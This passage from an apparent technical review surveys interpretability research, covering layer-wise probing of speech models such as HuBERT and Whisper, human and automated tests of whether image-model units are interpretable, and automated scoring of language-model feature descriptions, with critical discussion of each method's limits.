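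Phoneme information also peaks twice in the large model, at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19, with a dip between them where word information is high. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours did not have this dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the larger training set. Relations in Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar double peak.

The network may still hold the information where the profile dips. Pasad and colleagues measured only the frames inside each phoneme or word, and attention may have moved some of the information to other frames. The last two layers also broke the trend of the earlier layers, but they followed it when the researchers masked the input and examined only the masked frames. The results for the last layers therefore depend partly on whether the speech is masked, as it is in training.

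An experiment supports the view that the top layers specialise in the original training task. Pasad and colleagues reset the top three layers of the 12-layer model to random weights, then trained it to transcribe speech using ten minutes of labelled recordings. The reset lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of labelled recordings, resetting only the top layer worked best, and it lowered the error rate by just 0.4 percentage points.

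### Loss or targets?

*Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to 11 models. In wav2vec 2.0 and other models that predict the output of their own convolutions, phoneme and word information peaked in the intermediate layers and then dropped in later ones. In HuBERT and other models that predict clusters derived from a transformer layer, this information peaked closer to the top layer. In an untrained network, the representations hardly changed from one transformer layer to the next, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these patterns.

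FaST-VGS was an exception. It learned to match speech with images, yet the representations in its last layers also became more like the input again. Pasad and colleagues found the reason unclear, but the model started from wav2vec 2.0's weights and may have inherited the pattern.

This comparison is also relevant to the pipeline in BERT, because Tenney and colleagues' centre of gravity relies on the weights a model learns for mixing layers. When a model for a new task could mix all the layers, the weights it learned were a fairly poor guide to which layers worked best on their own, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. The word-identity score was a better guide, at 0.90.

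The training objectives of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in both their targets and how the loss scores a prediction. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) separates these two differences by comparing standard HuBERT with a version that uses wav2vec 2.0's type of loss. In the title, "training objective" refers only to the loss. Huo and Dunbar trained each version for two rounds of 250,000 steps and measured canonical correlations with phonemes, words and speakers.

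| | First round, either loss | Second round, either loss |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | MFCC clusters | Clusters of layer 6 activations |
| Peak for word identity | Layers 6–7, about 0.60 | Layer 9, about 0.66 |
| Phoneme identity after layer 9 | Falls sharply | Stays high |
| Speaker identity in the last layers | At its highest | Falls |

Changing the loss had no comparable effect. Longer training didn't explain the difference either, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 steps still looked like the first-round models. The second round also has five times as many clusters, but results from Hsu and colleagues suggest that the source of the clusters matters more than their number. When they varied the number of MFCC clusters from 50 to 500, the resulting speech recognisers' error rates stayed between 17.9% and 18.7%. Switching to 500 clusters from layer 6 cut the error rate to 11.9%.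 These figures measure recognition performance, however, not depth profiles.

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, followed the same change through training by training probes on every layer of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at saved checkpoints. Phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 of HuBERT after 250,000 steps of the first round, and at layer 9 after 250,000 steps of the second. Both rounds used the same loss and number of updates, so Tanibata and colleagues attribute the move to the second round's new targets.

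The best layer's position is weak evidence, since layer 5 led by less than 0.002 in the first round and the researchers trained each model only once. They rely more on averages over groups of layers. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average phoneme score (F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. This comparison is also flawed, because the second round was longer, at 400,000 steps. Still, the two comparisons agree, and Huo and Dunbar's results from rounds of equal length agree with them.

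The same probes show that "acoustic" and "linguistic" are poor labels for early and late layers. Phoneme boundaries are linguistic, but the probes found them about equally well at every layer, and best at layer 1 in wav2vec 2.0. These boundaries often coincide with abrupt changes in the sound. After only 100 training steps, probes for boundaries reached most of their final score, so the architecture and the input may supply much of this information. Absolute pitch was always easiest to read at layer 1, while pitch relative to the speaker's usual range was slightly easier to read in the middle layers. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the important difference is how far a property is from the raw sound.

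### Grammar before phonemes

The most surprising profile comes from *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT on 831 hours of Dutch, then tested each layer of the six models for nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax.

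The tests for phonemes, syllables, word forms and parts of speech measured how cleanly the activations separated into groups. The test for syntax used a linear map, trained so that distances between words matched their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. Another test used homophones, such as Dutch verb forms that are spelled differently but pronounced alike. Given three spoken words that all sound the same, it checked whether two examples of the same word were closer to each other than to the third.

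In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked one after another, and most properties of words and grammar peaked at layer 7. This broadly matches the earlier results for English. In second-round HuBERT, structure more abstract than word form peaked before phonemes, syllables and word forms did, then dropped off in the last layer, where the phonetic and word-form scores remained high.

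The training targets are a plausible explanation. Second-round HuBERT has to predict clusters that match phonemes fairly well. Context such as grammar can help it predict a masked sound, but the last layers then have to produce the cluster for that sound. Text decoders also have to turn context into one specific token at the end.

However, the targets don't fully determine what the network learns. Layer 6 of first-round HuBERT scored no better on parts of speech and syntax than a model trained only on non-speech sounds. Yet the second-round network, which learned to predict clusters from that layer, had a higher peak score than the first on every linguistic test.

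Some of the scores for abstract features may partly reflect simpler ones, because homophones can differ slightly in pronunciation and the text-based vectors that de Heer Kloots and colleagues used to test meaning also contain information about parts of words. All the test recordings came from one speaker. The scores use different scales, so only the positions of their peaks are comparable.

These experiments support an order in which properties close to the sound appear first and words need more layers, but not a fixed sequence from phonemes to words to meaning. A model's prediction targets affect which layers represent words and whether the last layers return to acoustics, as in wav2vec 2.0, or only to phonemes and word forms, as in second-round HuBERT.

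### Do word probes just read phonemes?

A probe that identifies the word "cat" may simply be detecting its three phonemes. In their 2026 study of words, Huo and Dunbar tested this by subtracting roughly each phoneme's average activation, as described earlier, and training the word probe on the remainder. They estimated the averages with a regression on standardised activations:

$$r_t = h_t - \hat{B}p_t$$

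Here $h_t$ is a frame's activation vector, $p_t$ has a 1 for the frame's phoneme and 0 for the others, and $\hat{B}p_t$ is the estimated average activation vector for that phoneme. Suppose the average for the vowel in "cat" and "cap" is $(2, 1)$, and the vowel frames are $(2.5, 1)$ in "cat" and $(1.5, 1)$ in "cap". Subtracting the average leaves $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$. Their average is now zero, so it no longer identifies the vowel, but the frames still differ by word.

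The probe classified a single frame as one of 8,217 words. With phoneme information removed, its accuracy still peaked at just over 90%, at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

Huo and Dunbar then removed triphones (a triphone is a phoneme together with both its neighbours), which cut accuracy substantially at most layers. At the same peak layers, accuracy for words of three to six phonemes also dropped, but it stayed well above the 50.3% achievable by guessing the most common word for each triphone.

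The removal was incomplete, but leftover phoneme information probably doesn't explain the result, because it was nearly constant across the middle layers while word accuracy varied a lot. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Huo and Dunbar used layer 9 of HuBERT to discover words without labels, removing phoneme information made the words grouped together more alike in pronunciation. Their average difference fell from 0.508 to 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the layer contained only phoneme information, the grouping should have got worse.

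This is good evidence that the middle and upper-middle layers combine information across a whole word, but not that they represent its meaning, since a sequence of four or more phonemes could also identify the word. The exact accuracies need some caution because Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation on frames but don't specify whether all frames from one spoken word stayed in the same fold. If those frames were split across folds, the probe could partly recognise particular recordings.

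### Models trained to produce text

Training a model to transcribe speech changes what its last layers do. Pasad and colleagues found that after wav2vec 2.0 had this extra training, representations in the final layers no longer became more similar to the input. In the 24-layer model, layers 19 to 24 all encoded word identity better. Their encoding of phonemes and word meaning improved less consistently, which is reasonable because the task rewards correct spelling.

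Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, learns from paired audio and text from the start. An encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the words. *DecoderLens* (2023) describes giving the decoder the output of an intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one. In Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, the decoder produced no text from the first seven. In one example, most of the correct transcript appeared at layer 15, with "news" in place of "in use", and layer 21 corrected the mistake. Translation seemed to need later layers than transcription.

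Like the logit lens, this method favours late layers, because the decoder was trained on only the last one's output. Empty output from layer 7 doesn't mean the layer has no information about words. A probe avoids this problem. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) used one to predict whether a word was singular or plural when both forms sound alike and only another word in the sentence reveals the answer. In Whisper-medium's encoder, accuracy jumped at layer 20, where the revealing word also began to contribute strongly. In the decoder, accuracy was close to 100%, but it was also very high in an untrained decoder, so the probe probably relied on the identity of the written word.

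Whisper's late layers also contain a lot of information that a transcript leaves out. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe for the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% accuracy at layer 0 of the encoder to a peak of 94.6% at layer 25, and that a probe for background noise peaked at 90.0% at layer 27. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), accuracy on seven speaking styles rose from about 51% at the first encoder layer of Whisper-large-v2 to about 83% at the last. The CKA similarity between styles was still at least 0.92 at every layer, presumably because style accounts for only a small part of the activations.

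Speaker information drops in the last layers of second-round HuBERT, which never sees text, while information about gender and style becomes easier to read deep in Whisper. These findings complicate the idea that training on text makes a network discard the voice and keep the words. The properties and measures differ between the two models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Speech models also retain fine details of pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied recordings of African American English in which speakers often drop the last consonant of a word such as "test". They compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper with 12 transformer layers of the same width. Probes on both models distinguished reduced from full pronunciations with high accuracy, and reduced words kept cues to the missing consonant.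 The comparison can't isolate the effect of learning from text, because the models differ in training data (960 hours for wav2vec 2.0 and about 680,000 for Whisper) as well as in objective.

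## Can people tell what a unit in an image model responds to?

Most of the depth profiles so far come from probes and similarity measures, which treat a layer as a whole. These methods don't show whether someone who has studied a single neuron could predict when it will fire. Image models suit this test well because people can compare pictures quickly.

The units tested are usually channels in a convolutional network or MLP neurons in a transformer. A channel applies the same set of weights at every position, so it produces a map of activations for each image.

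### Comparing units with a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely each unit's activity overlaps with things people had already labelled. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels.

For each unit $k$, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. They then enlarge its activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above that level, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the area of image $x$ labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union:

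$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose the marked areas cover 1,000 pixels across the dataset, dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and it gets the label of its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not how the networks compare.

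In AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), breaks the units down by layer using descriptions that people wrote. Other people then judged whether these descriptions and the automatic labels fitted the image patches that most activated each unit. The percentages in the second column were calculated from the counts.

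| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour | Texture | Object | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

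The kinds of concept that units respond to change with depth much as the usual account predicts. Whether the units also become easier to interpret depends on the labelling method. From the first layer to the last, the acceptance rate rises by 34 points for automatic labels but by only 9 for human descriptions.

Much of this gap comes from Broden's fixed list of concepts. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets a low score even if people can easily tell what it detects, and the list has far more concepts for objects than for simple patterns. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the interpretable units in the first layer.

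The 0.5% rule makes the problem worse for common colours. If black covered a fifth of all the pixels, a unit that fired only on black would score at most about 0.025 (0.005/0.2), too low to count as a black detector.

Bau and colleagues also showed that units can become harder to interpret without the layer losing any information. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A linear probe could still recover exactly as much from the rotated layer as from the original, because it could undo the rotation. This is strong evidence that training had aligned many concepts with individual units, and that the interpretability of units needs to be measured separately from how much a probe can decode from the layer.

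### Predicting a unit's response to new images

In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced a test that doesn't require a list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used it to compare nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Two new images, one from each extreme, appear between the two sets. The participant chooses which one fits the strongly activating set, rates their confidence on a three-point scale and learns whether the choice was right. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

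The test images are nearly as extreme as the references. To create 20 trials for a unit, the researchers use the 180 ImageNet images that activate it most as references and the next 20 as test images, then do the same with the images that activate it least. In a second version of the test, the references are synthetic images made by feature visualization.

Each participant completed at least five practice trials, 40 real ones and five obvious ones that checked their attention. The full dataset covers 767 units and 133,310 trials, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

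The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. With natural reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the plain vision transformer, both much newer than GoogLeNet, scored lower than it did. Synthetic references helped less than natural ones in every model tested with both, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on feature visualization alone.

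For each model, Zimmermann and colleagues also averaged the scores within each layer and calculated the rank correlation between a layer's score and its relative depth.

| Model | Correlation between depth and score |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 0.64 (p < 0.001) |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.39 (p < 0.01) |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 |
| ViT | 0.26 |
| DenseNet | 0.17 |
| ResNet | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.09 |
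| WideResNet | −0.16 |

Only the two CLIP models have a significant correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a large dataset may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The CLIP models learned from 400 million images and the ordinary ResNet and ViT from about a million, but CLIP also learned from captions instead of class labels, so either difference could explain the result. If captions are responsible, the result would give the language account some support within a network that processes only images.

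The other seven correlations don't rule out an effect of depth. The researchers sampled fewer than a hundred units per model, so each layer's average is based on few units. A rank correlation can also miss an effect if interpretability falls and then rises with depth. For example, Kim and colleagues' raters found features in the early and late layers of vision transformers easier to interpret than those in the middle, a pattern that could produce a correlation near zero.

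A score of 80% also overstates how well people understand these units, because the test images are so extreme. For two of the models, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but took the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so even at the 99th percentile, nearly 13,000 images activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Units that people predicted well in the easy version were not necessarily predictable in the harder ones.

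The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its strongest and to something else at moderate strength. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes the problem less likely, but a polysemantic neuron's responses to different things could overlap in strength and still produce a single peak. InceptionV1's curve neurons show why moderate activations matter, since curves produced their strongest activations but accounted for only about half of their average activation.

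### Guessing by elimination

People can also do well on the two-choice test without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if corn appears in the weakly activating references and in one of the test images, a participant can choose the other test image and probably be right, having learned only that the unit isn't a corn detector.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. For ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 from the 2023 study, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates the unit, so accuracy should have been about 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

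In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting each model's own baseline gives

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0 \quad \text{for ResNet-50}, \qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4 \quad \text{for ViT-B/32}.$$

ResNet-50's lead of 3 points becomes a deficit of 3.4. (Colin and colleagues print the second result as 27.)

This reversal depends on how the correction is made. Subtracting the baseline ignores that a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. As a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the gains are nearly equal, at 57.5% (23.0/40.0) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for ViT-B/32. Each baseline also has a margin of error of about 2 points. The control is good evidence that raw scores can't be used to rank these two models, but weaker evidence that the transformer is more interpretable.

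Differences in baseline also weaken the findings about depth. Baselines could differ between layers as well as between models, and Colin and colleagues report only one per model. In late CLIP layers, for instance, the weakly activating references might share an obvious subject more often than in early layers, making the wrong answer easier to rule out. The correlation of 0.64 would then partly reflect that difference.

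### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested SAE features instead of neurons, because superposition can give a single neuron several meanings. They compared two vision transformers trained on class labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four widely used general-purpose models of the same size as ViT-B. Two of the four, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are self-supervised, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

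For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier trained on top of the model. Some features were selected for more than one photograph, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 to 1,305 per model. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it activated in those photographs.

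The localizability test then showed a new photograph and asked participants to click where they thought the feature would fire. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the clicked point, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

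If the average value is higher than the values of 70% of the pixels, a click on a point with a value higher than 85% of them scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.3 = 0.75$, and a click on a point with a value higher than 35% of them scores 0.25.

A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. This average is even lower for a feature that fires in one small area, because most pixels are then below the mean.

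In the second test, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, a CLIP model measured the average similarity between the description and crops from the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. For agreement, a text model measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, the two tests had about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, localizability is multiplied by 100.

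| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Class labels | Class labels | Self-supervised | Self-supervised | Image–text pairs | Image–text pairs |
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

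ViT-B scored higher than all four general-purpose models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This counts against the intuition Joseph mentioned, that captions make CLIP easier to interpret than a plain vision transformer. CLIP scored lower than ViT-B even on plausibility, which Colin and colleagues measured using CLIP.

People were most confident about DINOv2, but it had the lowest localizability and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

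The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, and ViT-B's localizability lead over the best general-purpose model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S went from slightly ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP to behind both. Choosing features by their importance for ImageNet classes may also have favoured the two models trained on class labels. Such features may often fire on the main object in a photograph, where people would tend to click anyway.

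Features that fired in a small area were easier to understand. Across the six models, heatmap concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. The scoring formula doesn't explain this, since random clicks score lower on concentrated features.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is largely unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to support that. With so small a sample, even a correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into labelled regions was not statistically significant.

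The main limitation for studying depth is that they tested only each model's final representation, so their better tests can't show whether the features in layer 3 are easier to locate or describe than those in layer 10. The evidence about depth from human predictions still comes from the 2023 study, which used single neurons and a test that people could partly solve by elimination. Kim and colleagues examined SAE features at every layer, but only through ratings.

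### Replacing the judges with an image-similarity model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that using human judges to test every unit in just one network, GoogLeNet, which has about 7,000 units, would cost around 25,000 dollars. In a follow-up paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the two-choice test using DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

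Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image $q$ and a set of references $E$. With $+$ for strongly activating images and $-$ for weakly activating ones, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

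Suppose the strongly activating test image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other test image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The sum in brackets is $0.60 - 0.30 - 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.40$. With an invented $\alpha$ of 5, $p$ is 0.88.

Rearranging the terms shows that the automated test has the same weakness as the human one. The strong references contribute $0.60 - 0.35 = 0.25$ to the sum, and the weak ones contribute $0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$. If the strong references were uninformative and contributed zero, $p$ would still be 0.68.

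The MIS predicts human scores on the two-choice test, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human data limits the correlation to 0.82. They also used the MIS to select, from the untested units in each of two networks, the 42 predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, then ran the human test on them. People did best on the units with high MIS and worst on those with low MIS. But the MIS may partly be predicting answers that people reach by elimination.

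Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. On average, the score started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers combined, the score's correlation with relative depth was 0.85.

This result is compatible with the weak correlations in the human study because the two figures measure different things. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the layers from all the models into 30 groups by depth and averaged each group before calculating the correlation. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers at the same depth, so a small trend can produce a high correlation. Depth may therefore affect interpretability on average across hundreds of models but be a poor predictor of any particular layer's interpretability.

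The trend with depth may instead be due to layer width. Scores also rose with a layer's relative width, and convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers. Under the superposition hypothesis, units in a wider layer are less likely to store several features each, which could make them easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that depth and width may be confounded.

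Neither explanation predicts the effect of training. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average score was well above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then slowly declined as the network became more accurate. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, suggests that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret. The untrained network's units seemed to depend heavily on colour. Units can therefore score highly by responding to something simple, whether or not the network has learned anything useful.

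The later version also includes a small comparison of a layer's original units with features from two kinds of SAE, which showed no systematic difference in the score. This raises some doubt about whether switching from neurons to SAE features makes an image model easier to understand. However, DreamSim measures only how similar pictures look. A feature for the gap between two objects, one of the middle-layer features that Kim and colleagues describe, could fire for photographs that look quite different and get a low score even if it responded consistently.

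## Automated scores for text, sound and image features

DreamSim can estimate whether two pictures look alike, but it can't describe what a unit responds to. For text models, researchers usually have another language model write that description. The same model or a different one then uses the description to predict when the unit will fire. The automated interpretability score measures how good those predictions are.

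### Guessing activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method with GPT-4 as the writer of the descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues used a slightly cheaper version for their SAE features:

1. They took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's activation at every token, and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
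2. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 most strongly activating fragments, with the activations, and asked it to explain when the feature fires.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and asked it to guess the activation at every token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the guesses are perfect, and 0 means they don't track the activations at all. Among the first five features in layer 1 of a small Pythia model, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

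Scores drop when all the fragments are random, because strongly activating fragments make the test easier. But ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, which may not include any strong activations of a rare feature, so the random version probably underestimates how good a description is.

GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, according to OpenAI's announcement. Most of the descriptions seem to have been poor. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a guide to these methods, gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Directions in the same layer that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be easy to explain averaged 0.718. The layer contained directions that were much easier to describe than its neurons, as we would expect under superposition, but the optimised directions had an advantage because the researchers had searched for high scores.

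*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron fired on all text that referred to the described concept and on no other text, and whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little causal support.

### Detection, fuzzing and intruders

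In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that a description of an SAE feature should first of all separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description.

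In their detection test, the judge model receives the description and five unmarked passages at a time and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether all the marks are right.

Suppose a feature fires on the names of months. The judge receives eight passages, four of which activate the feature. It picks three of the four but misses one where the month appears only as "Oct.", and it wrongly picks a passage about soldiers on the march. It has judged six of the eight correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75, while guessing would give about 0.5.

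Some researchers ask for ratings from 0 to 10 instead. If the activating passages get 9, 8, 7 and 3 and the others get 6, 2, 1 and 0, the activating passage has the higher rating in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of an activating and a non-activating passage. This share, 0.94, is the AUROC, for which chance is also 0.5. Counting ratings above 5 as a yes gives the same judgements as before, with an accuracy of only 0.75, so an accuracy from one paper can't be compared with an AUROC from another.

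Detection and fuzzing can give the same feature very different scores. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fired on certain uses of words such as "is", and its description mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked verbs fitted the description, but 0.43 on detection, because the description didn't indicate which passages would contain a verb that activated the feature.

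Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). They estimate that, with Llama as the judge, fuzzing costs about $700 per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

The score also depends on which passages are used to write the description. For one feature, the most strongly activating passages led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. For a feature related to food, the most strongly activating passages gave the better score. They made the pattern obvious (0.89), while passages from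 the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles (0.54).

An imprecise description can still get a high detection score. The non-activating passages are random, and most are unrelated to the feature, so "names of months" might score well even if the feature fires only on months in dates of birth. Paulo and colleagues mention evidence that many existing descriptions can't distinguish a feature from others with similar directions.

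An intruder test doesn't need a description of the feature. The judge sees, for example, four passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The test can show that the activating passages have something in common even if nobody can name it, but it doesn't identify what that is.

### Describing what a feature does

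All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

Their intervention score measures how easily a judge can recognise such an effect. They cut off a prompt at the first token where the feature fires and let the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The judge then estimates how probable the description $z$ is after each version:

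$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the description "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.01 after the normal text, that prompt contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the score. Amplifying a feature strongly enough could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the amplification so that every feature they compare changes the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount.

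In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature that looks uninterpretable from its inputs may therefore have a recognisable effect on the output.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score both the input and output sides of each feature. They use an agent that writes descriptions, runs experiments and revises the descriptions that fail. For the input side, a language model uses the description to write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the first group that activates the feature and the share of the second group that doesn't.

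For the output side, they amplify the feature and record which tokens become more or less likely. The output score is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for covered tokens that became less likely. Suppose amplification raises "sand", "wave" and "tax" by 3, 2 and 1 points, and lowers "river" by 1.5. The description "things at the seaside" covers "sand" and "wave", which account for 5 of the 6 points, so it scores 0.83. "Nature words" covers the same 5 points but also "river", so it loses $1.5/6$ and scores 0.58.

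Liu and colleagues compared the two descriptions of each of 215 Gemma-2-2B features that had passed both tests. For 70.7% of the features, the descriptions did not express the same concept. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which have no apparent connection to it.

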